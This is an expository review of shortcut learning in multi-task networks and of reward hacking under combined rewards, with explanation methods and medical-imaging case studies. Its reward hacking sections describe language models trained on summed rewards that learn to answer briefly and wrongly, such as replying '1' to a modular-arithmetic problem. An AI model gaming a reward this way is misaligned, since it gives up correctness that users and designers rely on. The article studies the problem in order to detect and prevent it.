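# Using explanation methods to find shortcuts in models trained on several objectives

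## What are shortcuts, multiple objectives and explanation methods?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule or behaviour that scores well in training but is not the one the designers wanted. One example involves a neural network trained to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, from infancy to post-puberty, which a radiologist does by examining the bones. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital's tag, the letters "MGH", onto the training images of the pre-puberty group only. A network can then identify that group by finding the tag, without learning anything about the bones of a pre-pubescent hand, and it will do very well on any test images prepared in the same way.

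Shortcuts like the tag that Adebayo and colleagues planted can also arise by accident. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained on chest radiographs from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Technicians place a metal token on the patient, which shows up in the corner of the image. The tokens often differ between hospitals, so a network that can recognise the token can identify the hospital and use it to predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone and got an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia ranks above a random patient without it, and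 random guessing gives 0.5. The network they trained on both hospitals together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third hospital system in Indiana.

The link between tag and age group is a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Adebayo and colleagues add that deciding which signals are spurious takes domain expertise. A spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only if the model relies on it. A network trained on tagged images may still use the bones to predict age group.

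It is hard to tell these two networks apart with ordinary testing. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also work on test pictures from the same source. The network had learned position, but this showed only when the shapes were moved to other positions. The paper says that which rule is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", since nothing in the training data makes shape the right answer.

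Geirhos and colleagues use the word shortcut only for rules that work on ordinary test data but fail on data of a different kind. This definition excludes a case that Zech and colleagues describe. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes appear in many of the positive images, and a network may learn to detect the tube. This rule might also work well at other hospitals, since doctors there use tubes too, but it would miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet. Defining a shortcut as a rule that differs from what the designers wanted covers this case too, but it requires someone to specify what they wanted.

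### Reward hacking

Many systems, including language models, are trained partly with reinforcement learning. The model (called a policy) produces some behaviour, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This measured reward is a proxy for the true reward, which is the score the designers would give if they could write down everything they care about. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the outcome the designers wanted gets worse.

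Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal condition. Write J(π) for the reward that policy π earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The two rewards rank the policies π and π′ in opposite orders. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, then moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward.

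Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at one point. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have the two rooms clean. If the robot is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible, even though the reward is still an incomplete proxy for what the owner values. In a third version, which matters more for what follows, the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3, and the robot earns one point for each. This proxy includes every room but gives them the wrong weights, so it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1 point), while the owner values the first at 2.5 and the second at 3.

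The condition is easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set of policies includes every policy that picks its actions with some probability, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. Hackability therefore means that a reversal exists somewhere, though training may not have found it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving for a simulated car.

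Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that shortcuts and reward hacks both come from compression. An evaluator reduces many criteria to one score, so behaviours as different as writing a valid proof and fabricating one can earn the same score. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

### Several tasks, or several rewards

An objective is one criterion a model is trained on, and a model can have several in two rather different ways.

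In multi-task learning, one network predicts several labels. The tasks usually share an encoder, a stack of layers that turns the input into internal features, and every task's output uses those features. Zech and colleagues trained their pneumonia networks this way, to predict nine diagnoses. They cared only about pneumonia and included the other eight to improve training. Each task has its own label and error rate, so anyone can check the pneumonia output separately. But the tasks share features, so the pneumonia output can also use one that the network learned for an enlarged heart, whether or not a doctor would want it to.

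With several rewards, the objectives merge before training acts on them. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe how this works for language models. Each response earns a list of separate rewards, its reward profile r₁, …, rₖ. A rule then combines the list into one number, the aggregate reward, and often that rule is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

Usually one reward is primary and scores the main task, while the rest are auxiliary and score secondary properties such as brevity or format. In one example, the model has to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A correct answer scores 1, and an answer under 200 tokens (word fragments) scores another 1. A model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the correct answer, 4. A model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards replied "1" in 8 tokens. With correctness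 listed first, the reward profiles are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both add up to 1, and the theory of combined rewards explains why training can then settle on the wrong answer.

Giving up some of one objective to gain on another is not in itself a fault. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another, and a Pareto trade-off is a choice between Pareto optimal policies. Shortcuts can be Pareto optimal too. Any policy that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards with positive weights is Pareto optimal, because an alternative that gained on one reward and lost on none would have a larger sum. On a problem that the model cannot solve in under 200 tokens, even the short wrong answer is Pareto optimal, since no available answer is both short and right. Li and colleagues note that Pareto optimality among the listed rewards is not sufficient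 when policies are judged by a true reward that was not available in training.

Only the designers' intention can then separate a trade-off from a shortcut. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% while answers become half as long. A company that pays for every token may have chosen its weights to get this result, but it would be a failure for a team that wanted answers to be short only when they could be short and correct. Li and colleagues find the same dependence in a simple mathematical model, where the same trained policy counts as hacking under some true rewards and not under others. If nobody wrote the intention down, the only record of it is the weights, which are themselves in question.

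### What explanation methods take in and give out

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main families of such methods.

Feature attribution gives each part of a model's input a share of one output, such as the score for "pre-puberty". For an image, the result is a heat map. The simplest version computes the gradient, which is how fast the score would change with a small change to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. If the classifier relies on the tag, the heat map should highlight the tag.

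Concept methods explain a model in terms of concepts a person can name. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of them, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user supplies examples of a concept, such as striped objects, as well as random images and images of a class, such as zebras. TCAV fits a linear boundary between the activations (the network's internal values at some layer) for striped images and those for random ones, and uses the direction perpendicular to the boundary to represent "striped". For each zebra image, it then computes whether a small step in that direction raises the model's zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which it does, a number between 0 and 1. Any collection of images yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times,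 and discard concepts whose TCAV score does not differ reliably from 0.5. To test the hand classifier this way, the user would have to think of tags before supplying images with them.

Training-point ranking takes one test input and orders the training examples by their influence, which is how much the model's error on that input would change if the example had counted for more in training. Retraining the model once per example would be impractical, so a technique called influence functions estimates the change from gradients. If the test input is a radiograph with a tag and the top-ranked training images all have tags too, the model may be relying on the tag.

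The other families work on the network's internals. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's internal representations. Researchers train it on activations for many inputs, labelled with the property (which hospital, for instance). The accuracy of its predictions indicates whether the representations contain that information.

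A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes activations h from one place in the network, over a large collection of inputs, and rewrites each of them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the standard form, training minimises the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where z holds the feature values and D(z) is the reconstruction of h. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises large feature values and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. (This is itself a weighted sum of two objectives.) People, or another language model, then look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and give it a name.

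Activation patching tests how much one place in a network affects the output by replacing the activations there with those from another input that differs in one respect. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones, and records how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across the network gives a map of where the landmark matters. If the two inputs were instead the Colosseum sentence in English and in Italian, the map would show where the language matters. To measure the change in output, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the gap between the scores of the right word and a wrong one, rather than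 the raw probability of a single word.

### Observing and intervening

Probing yields correlational evidence, while patching yields causal evidence. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, correlational evidence shows that some internal quantity tracks a property, and causal evidence shows that changing only that quantity changes the output in the direction the claim predicts.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe at some layer predicts the refusals accurately, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer produces refusals, because earlier layers may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. Testing this requires overwriting the activations and checking whether the refusal rate changes. If it does,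 the layer matters under the conditions tested, but it may not be the whole mechanism, and the result may not hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the refusal). Joshi and colleagues are equally strict about sparse autoencoders, since a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well is one description of them and there may be others. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) treats the inference that a model uses whatever can be decoded from it as part of a wider tendency towards false positives in interpretability research.

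Gradient-based methods fall between the two. A gradient describes how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in the input, whereas deleting a hospital tag is a large change. Barez and colleagues class attribution as descriptive, and point out that a follow-up experiment that removes the highlighted features can test the causal claim.

The pneumonia study contains both sorts of evidence. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The images therefore contain the cue, but this doesn't show that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, the researchers trained pneumonia networks on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, that differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals. The networks relied more on the cue when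 the hospital was a better predictor of the disease. With equal pneumonia rates at the two hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With pneumonia rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana.

An easier intervention works on a model that is already trained, and Adebayo and colleagues use it to confirm that their flawed networks are flawed. They take radiographs that have no tag and that the network assigns to another age group, add the tag, and count how many switch to pre-puberty. This requires no access to the network's internals, but someone has to suspect the tag first. Tests of explanation methods examine whether explanations can lead someone to suspect it.

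An intervention that changes nothing is hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the output. Disabling one leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who only disables components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Starting from a broken run and restoring one component at a time finds both. If the output needs both components, disabling them one at a time finds both, but restoring them one at a time finds neither. A classifier that has learned to use the bones as well as the tag may well resemble the first circuit. Covering the tag would then leave its answer unchanged, even though the tag may decide the answer for a child whose bones are hard to read.

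## How does learning several tasks together create shortcuts?

When a network learns several tasks at once, the features that one task properly depends on can serve as a shortcut for another, even if nobody has added an irrelevant cue like the tag on the hand X-rays. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that learns both to recognise cows and to classify scenes. The scene task requires the background of each photograph, so the shared encoder has to keep it, and the cow output can then use it too. If most of the cows in the training photographs stand in pastures, using the background improves the training score but makes the network worse at recognising cows standing in rivers.

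Even a network trained only to recognize cows may learn to look for pasture, and Hu and colleagues argue that adding a second task increases this risk in two ways. First, each output can use more irrelevant features. Second, the labels can be confounded with each other. A confounder is a hidden variable that makes two other things go together, as hot weather does with crime and ice cream sales. It usually links a label to an irrelevant feature, but in multi-task learning it can also link two labels, which is called label-label confounding. For instance, the places where people took the photographs determine how often "cow" and "pasture" occur together, and that rate will be different in another collection of photographs.

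### When borrowing pays

Hu and colleagues prove their main claim for a simple case with two tasks, a and b. Each label, Yₐ or Y_b, is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two agree with probability m:

P(Yₐ = Y_b) = m.

Each task has its own features, Fₐ and F_b, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depends only on that task's label. By Proposition 1, the best possible classifier for task a gives non-zero weight to F_b if m is not 0.5, even though F_b has no causal connection with Yₐ.

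The proof shows how much weight. Write sₐ for the evidence that Fₐ gives about Yₐ, and s_b for the evidence that F_b gives about Y_b (each is a weighted sum of the features). Rearranged, the best classifier's log-odds that Yₐ is +1 are

2sₐ + log [ (m e^(s_b) + (1 − m) e^(−s_b)) / (m e^(−s_b) + (1 − m) e^(s_b)) ].

When m = 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the second term is zero, so the classifier uses only task a's features. When m = 1, the second term is 2s_b and the classifier relies equally on both sets of features. For m between 0.5 and 1, the size of the second term is at most log(m/(1 − m)), the size it would have if Y_b were known for certain.

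Suppose the labels "cow" and "pasture" agree in 90% of the training photographs. A clearly visible pasture then multiplies the odds of a cow by 9. If the animal's appearance alone puts the odds at three to one against a cow, the pasture changes them to three to one in favour. Those odds are correct for the training data, but in a collection where cows and pastures are unrelated, they should stay at three to one against.

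The second part of the proposition covers m = 0.5. With a limited number of examples, some of task b's features will match task a's labels by chance, and a trained classifier will give them some weight as well.

The proof assumes a classifier that already has both sets of features, however the encoder was trained. But a single-task network that sees the whole photograph also has the pasture in its input, and the pasture predicts its label just as well. Hu and colleagues reply that single-task training can drop the other task's features from the encoder if no confounder links those features to the label. When the labels are correlated, however, the features of one task are correlated with the label of the other. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) describes this in a small model trained on one task and then reused for another. Training removed the second task's features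 when they were uncorrelated with the first's, but correlated features could remain intact enough for the second task to use. So in theory both single-task and multi-task networks can benefit from using the other task's features, and only experiments can show whether multi-task networks do so more.

### Measuring how much a network borrows

Hu and colleagues ran the comparison on two artificial data sets, in which they knew which features were relevant to each task. Multi-MNIST places two handwritten digits side by side, and the tasks are to name the left digit and the right digit. No pair of digits appears in both the training and test images, so learning which digits go together will mislead a network during testing. Multi-SEM (SEM stands for structural equation model) has numerical features for predicting two yes-or-no labels, which agree at different rates in training and testing.

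To measure borrowing, they defined a spurious score from gradients. For each feature F, let G(F) be the absolute gradient of the network's output for the correct label with respect to F, summed over the data. The score is the share of the total that falls on the features irrelevant to the task:

ρ = (sum of G(F) over irrelevant features) / (sum of G(F) over all features).

A network that ignores the irrelevant features scores 0. On Multi-MNIST, a right-digit classifier equally sensitive to both halves of the image would score 0.5.

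| | Multi-SEM, single-task | Multi-SEM, multi-task | Multi-MNIST, single-task | Multi-MNIST, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.846 |
| Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

On both data sets, the multi-task network fits the training data slightly better, does worse on the shifted data and has the higher spurious score. Hu and colleagues take the training accuracies as evidence against the common explanation that the tasks compete for the network's capacity or pull its weights in opposite directions, because either problem should have made the network fit the training data worse. They also drew saliency maps (gradient heat maps) for the right-digit classifier, and the multi-task version responded more to pixels on the left. Saliency maps can mislead people who don't know what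 to look for, but here the researchers knew that half of every image was irrelevant by design.

The effect on Multi-MNIST is not large. The accuracies fall by 2.8 points, and the results for the separate digits have error bars of 1.5 to 1.9 points. The single-task score of 0.261 also shows that a network can be sensitive to the wrong digit without having to classify it, as one would expect from the proof.

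In an appendix, the multi-task spurious score rises from 0.328 with two tasks to 0.594 with eight, while validation accuracy falls from 0.846 to 0.719. The table is labelled Multi-SEM, but its two-task figures match those the main text gives for Multi-MNIST, so it isn't clear which data set the numbers come from. Part of the rise in the spurious score is arithmetic, because more of the features count as irrelevant when there are more tasks. If every task has equally many features, a network that is equally sensitive to all of them scores 0.5 with two tasks and 0.875 with eight. The single-task score also rises, from 0.261 to 0.435. The gap between the multi-task and single-task scores is better evidence than the rise itself, and it grows from 0.067 to 0.159.

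### Separating the tasks again

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose MT-CRL (multi-task causal representation learning), which replaces the single encoder with several modules, eight in most of their experiments. A table of weights between 0 and 1 controls how much each task uses each module. Training adds penalties that keep the modules' outputs uncorrelated and push each task to use only a few modules.

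MT-CRL adds a further penalty meant to distinguish relevant modules from borrowed ones. For each weight in the table, the gradient shows whether relying more on that module would reduce the task's error. A module that captures pasture may help the cow task in the training data and hurt it in data where cows stand elsewhere. MT-CRL therefore computes the gradients on both the training set and a validation set, and penalises the difference. This requires validation data in which the correlation between the tasks has changed, so a random sample held back from the training data wouldn't work.

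MT-CRL raised accuracy on Multi-MNIST from 0.846 to 0.915. It improved on ordinary multi-task learning by an average of 5.5% across five benchmarks, which included film ratings, street scenes and photographs of interiors. The gain was 3.0% without the penalty on gradient differences.

Hu and colleagues found a shortcut in the film ratings that nobody had planted. They treated each genre as a task and included the words of the title among the inputs. In the ordinary multi-task model, one module helped to predict ratings of children's films in the training data but harmed predictions on later data. Its most influential title words included "die". They suggest that this is because "club" occurs in some children's titles and also appears alongside such words in the titles of crime and war films. After training with MT-CRL, the module for children's films responded to "Alice" and "Jungle" instead.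 The explanation for "die" is a guess made after the fact, but the mismatch between training and validation gradients is a usable warning sign even without a prior idea of what the shortcut might be.

In the same experiments, PCGrad, a method that only adjusts the tasks' gradients when they conflict, improved results on Multi-MNIST by 4.5%, more than the 3.3% gained by going back to single-task networks. That is hard to explain if shortcuts in the encoder caused the whole loss and conflicts in training caused none of it. On three of the five benchmarks, single-task networks did worse than ordinary multi-task ones, by 12.2% on the interiors benchmark, so sharing helped overall there, whatever the networks borrowed from other tasks.

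### What later studies add

Earlier in 2022, *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (Makino, 2022) addressed much the same problem, in which hidden variables influence the labels but not the input. Its method leaves training unchanged. At prediction time, it chooses all the labels jointly and discounts how often each combination occurred in training, with one adjustable number controlling the discount. This made four multi-task methods more robust when the mix of labels changed. *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning* (2023) extends the argument about confounding to networks that train on many tasks to learn new ones quickly.

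In recommender systems, a model can use its prediction for one task as a shortcut for another. *ORCA* (2025) studies models that predict whether a user will click on an item and how long the user will then stay. The predictions of time spent lean heavily towards very short and very long visits, which the paper attributes partly to spurious correlations with clicking. To correct this, it gives more weight to examples where the click prediction is accurate but the time prediction is poor, because it hypothesizes that the time prediction has followed the click prediction too closely in these cases.

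A more recent paper goes after methods such as PCGrad directly. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-MTL*, argue that rebalancing the tasks' gradients cannot remove a shortcut that the shared features already contain. Their theorem concerns an encoder that mixes stable features with nuisance variation, such as lighting, at an angle ψ. For any method that only reweights gradients, there is some task and some change of conditions for which the error grows by at least

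c · sin²(ψ) · ‖Σ_T − Σ_S‖,

where Σ_S and Σ_T describe the spread of the nuisance variation in the old and new conditions and c is a positive constant. The bound is zero only if ψ is zero, meaning that the encoder doesn't mix the two, or if the conditions stay the same. The theorem assumes a linear model with normally distributed features.

Wu and colleagues' own method splits the encoder's output into a semantic stream, which every task uses, and a residual stream, which no task uses. When they trained on streets from a video game and tested on photographs of real ones, it had the best segmentation score of the methods compared, 0.5435 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was a very small gain over the plain sum of the task losses, which scored 0.5407. PCGrad scored 0.5047. Depth estimates improved more clearly, with an average error of 0.098 against 0.135 for the plain sum. Wu and colleagues contrast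 their split with MT-CRL, which routes tasks to modules. The split also solves a different problem from MT-CRL, because it removes variation that no task needs. All the tasks still draw on one semantic stream, so a cow output could go on using a background that the scene task requires.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) comes closer to the original set-up. Müller and Berens train a network on a main task and a second task whose correlation with the first reverses at test time. In one of their data sets, the main task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the second is to identify the patient's sex. Their networks give each task its own part of the encoder's output, and some add a penalty on the statistical dependence between the two parts. Reliance on the shortcut varied with the strength of the correlation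 in training. The best results came from combining this separation with rebalanced data, in which the rarer pairings of the two labels appear more often. Rebalancing brings m back towards 0.5, so the proposition would predict this result. Müller and Berens also found differences between the networks' internal representations that did not show up in the classification scores.

Neither of these 2026 studies compares how much single-task and multi-task networks borrow, so the evidence that a second task increases borrowing still comes mainly from the two artificial data sets of 2022.

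There is also evidence that adding a second task can discourage a shortcut. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) generated 1,000 points, each with one relevant and one spurious feature. The two features pointed to the same label for 900 of the points. To discourage the shortcut, they added the task of reconstructing both features from noisy copies. This task favours the feature that varies more, which in their data was the relevant one. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the model handles worst.

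The result depended on how tightly the total weight in the shared layer was limited. Under a tight limit, adding the second task raised worst-group accuracy from 64.15% to 94.02%. Under a loose limit, adding it lowered worst-group accuracy from 48.30% to 0%. When the limit is tight, putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the other, so the layer has to favour the feature that helps with both tasks. When the limit is loose, the layer can keep both features, and the main task can then rely on the spurious one, much as in Hu and colleagues' account.

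The gains were smaller on real data. For a pretrained image model classifying land birds and water birds on misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 80.1% with reconstruction alone and 83.3% with reconstruction plus a penalty on the shared features. The combination didn't help models trained from scratch. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, tested the related belief that multi-task networks cope better with corrupted images and found only light evidence that more tasks improve transfer to new data. They also found that gradients can conflict more between examples of one task than between tasks, which is another reason to doubt that gradient conflict is what distinguishes multi-task learning.

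A second task can strengthen or weaken a shortcut. The effect depends largely on whether the two tasks' labels are correlated, which features are useful for the second task, and how much capacity the shared layers have.

### Using a second task as a test

In medicine, it is often unclear whether a feature is a shortcut. Age affects both how a chest X-ray looks and the risk of disease, so a model that uses age may be doing what a doctor would do. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) counts the use of such an attribute as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. The paper's test trains the model to predict the attribute as a second task and varies how strongly the model learns it.

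The test has four steps, which they first applied to networks that detect effusion on chest X-rays from the NIH:

1. Measure how strongly the network encodes age. They freeze the trained network and fit a linear probe that predicts age from its last internal layer. The smaller the probe's average error, the stronger the encoding.
2. Measure unfairness. They estimate how the rates of true and false positives change with the patient's age, and average the two slopes, ignoring their signs. A value of 0 means no steady change, and 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade of life.
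3. Vary the encoding. They add an output that predicts age and multiply its gradient by a chosen number before it reaches the shared layers. A positive number makes those layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them discard it. With 25 multipliers and five random seeds for each, this produces 125 networks.
4. Check whether unfairness moves with encoding across these networks, using a rank correlation. They leave out networks with an AUC below 0.8.

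The probe predicted age from the ordinary effusion network, which had no age output, with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gives an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age reaches 6.4. The effusion network therefore encoded some information about age. It was also unfair, as were the networks for two other findings, with values between 0.01 and 0.02, but this doesn't establish that encoding age caused the unfairness.

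To check the test, Brown and colleagues also made two altered versions of the data by leaving out some patients. Patients with effusion were 11.2 years older on average than those without it in the biased version, and roughly the same age in the balanced version. They then applied the test to two other problems: race in a network that detects enlarged hearts, and age in one that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding goes with more unfairness (the signs for age are reversed, since a larger probe error means weaker encoding).

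| Condition | Attribute | Age gap between patients with and without it | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 3.1 years | 0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | 11.2 years | 0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | roughly none | −0.116 | 0.218 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | | 0.469 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 18.6 years | 0.177 | 0.075 |

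The test behaved as it should on effusion, giving a strong signal where the researchers had strengthened the link between age and effusion and none where they had removed it. The results also agree with the proposition about correlated labels, since the same age output systematically affected fairness only where age and effusion were correlated. The shortcut could not be detected from average AUC, which was slightly higher on the biased data (0.901) than on the original (0.882) because age now carried more information about the label. Forcing the network to discard age roughly halved the unfairness on the biased data but slightly lowered AUC. For enlarged hearts there was no such trade-off, and some of the 125 networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

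For acne, the unfairness apparently had a cause other than a shortcut. Patients with acne were much younger than the rest, the network encoded age strongly (the probe's error was 9.58 years), and its performance changed by up to 53% per decade of age. These findings suggest a shortcut, but varying how strongly the network encoded age did not systematically change fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older patients, who are also rare in the training data, or less reliable labels for some groups. If one of those is right, removing age from the network would be the wrong fix, and more pictures of older patients might help.

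From this negative result, it is safer to conclude that age encoding explains little of the unfairness in the acne diagnoses than that it explains none. The correlation of 0.177 is not far below the 0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and the two p-values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

The effusion networks also allow a direct comparison between the information a network encodes and how it behaves. Brown and colleagues selected those from which a probe could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. The 24 trained on balanced data had an average unfairness of 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, while the 43 trained on biased data averaged 0.0384, or 47% per decade. The probe's results alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

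A probe can find age in a network's internal values even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on it, because the probe and the diagnosis are separate calculations on those values. Suppose the last layer held two numbers, one that tracks fluid around the lungs and one that tracks age. A probe for age would succeed by putting its weight on the second number. The effusion output has its own weights, and if its weight on the second number is zero, changing that number doesn't change the diagnosis. A real layer has many more values and rarely separates them so neatly, but the same holds. It is safer to infer from a failed probe that the network doesn't use age as a shortcut, since a network can't use age without encoding it somewhere. But the probe might have missed an encoding too complicated for a linear rule.

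Similarly, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites experiments on synthetic brain scans in which networks encoded some signals that they did not use for the main task. Many tools nevertheless look for shortcuts mainly in what a network encodes. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combine more than 20 detection methods in their toolkit, *SHORTKIT-ML*. They treat a shortcut as present when a model's internal representation carries information about a sensitive attribute beyond what the diagnosis accounts for. By this definition, a fair network trained on balanced data could count as having a shortcut merely because age can be read from its representation.

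Cajas and colleagues applied 13 of the methods to seven image models on chest X-rays, and between 6 and 8 methods flagged the patient's sex in every model. But three of the 13 also gave a false alarm every time on artificial data that contained no signal. Without those three, between 3 and 5 of the remaining 10 flagged sex. The researchers recommend this adjusted count, and it is reasonable evidence that the models encode sex. An intervention is needed to test whether a diagnosis built on the models would depend on it.

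Shortcut testing is such an intervention, but it needs the attribute recorded for each patient, enough patients in each group to measure fairness reliably, and over a hundred trained networks. Someone also has to suspect the attribute first, as with adding a tag to clean X-rays. If the multiplier doesn't vary the encoding over a wide range, the correlation means little. Because each point in the correlation is a newly trained network, the result describes a way of training rather than any single network. Brown and colleagues state that it shows whether shortcut learning is statistically present in the training setup, but not how strong it is. A hospital that has bought a network would learn that networks trained the same way tend to use age, but would still have to test its own.

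## How can adding rewards together favour the wrong behaviour?

Training on several rewards optimises only their total, so a model can raise that total by giving up the reward that matters most. Li and colleagues, whose model answered "1" to the problem about 46⁹²⁵, show that this can happen even when each reward measures something the designers want.

Their analysis concerns GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training language models on rewards. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, gives each response an advantage of

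(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

### A choice between two behaviours

Li and colleagues consider a single prompt and two yes-or-no rewards, a primary one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. The policy chooses between three actions:

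- The auxiliary-favouring action, such as a bare guess, always earns the auxiliary reward. It also earns the primary reward with probability η.
- The primary-favouring action, such as working through the problem, earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.
- The null action earns nothing.

The compatibility of the two rewards, η, is the chance that one response satisfies both. The primary success rate, ρ, is low when the problem is hard.

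Suppose that η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and that training uses the plain sum of the two rewards.

| | Auxiliary-favouring action | Primary-favouring action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the primary reward | 0.10 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 |
| Chance of the auxiliary reward | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Average total | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The auxiliary-favouring action has the higher total, even though it is correct only 10% of the time. The two actions are equally likely to earn both rewards, so their totals differ because of the other 90% of cases. In those cases, the auxiliary-favouring action always earns one point, while the primary-favouring action earns one point 90% of the time. In general, the gap between the totals is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), which is largest when the primary task is hard and the two rewards rarely occur together.

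Theorem 1 extends this to any symmetric rule for combining the two rewards, meaning one that gives the same result if they are swapped. The rule must give a higher value for earning one reward than for earning neither, and at least as high a value for earning both as for earning one. If η and ρ are also below 1, GRPO's average update drives the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action to 1 from any starting policy.

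The proof compares the two actions under the same random draw. With probability η, both actions earn both rewards. Otherwise, the auxiliary-favouring action always earns one reward, and the primary-favouring action earns one or none. A symmetric rule treats the two rewards equally, so the auxiliary-favouring action's combined reward is never lower and is sometimes higher. If the rest of the group stays the same, raising a response's reward never lowers its advantage. The auxiliary-favouring action therefore has the higher average advantage under any policy.

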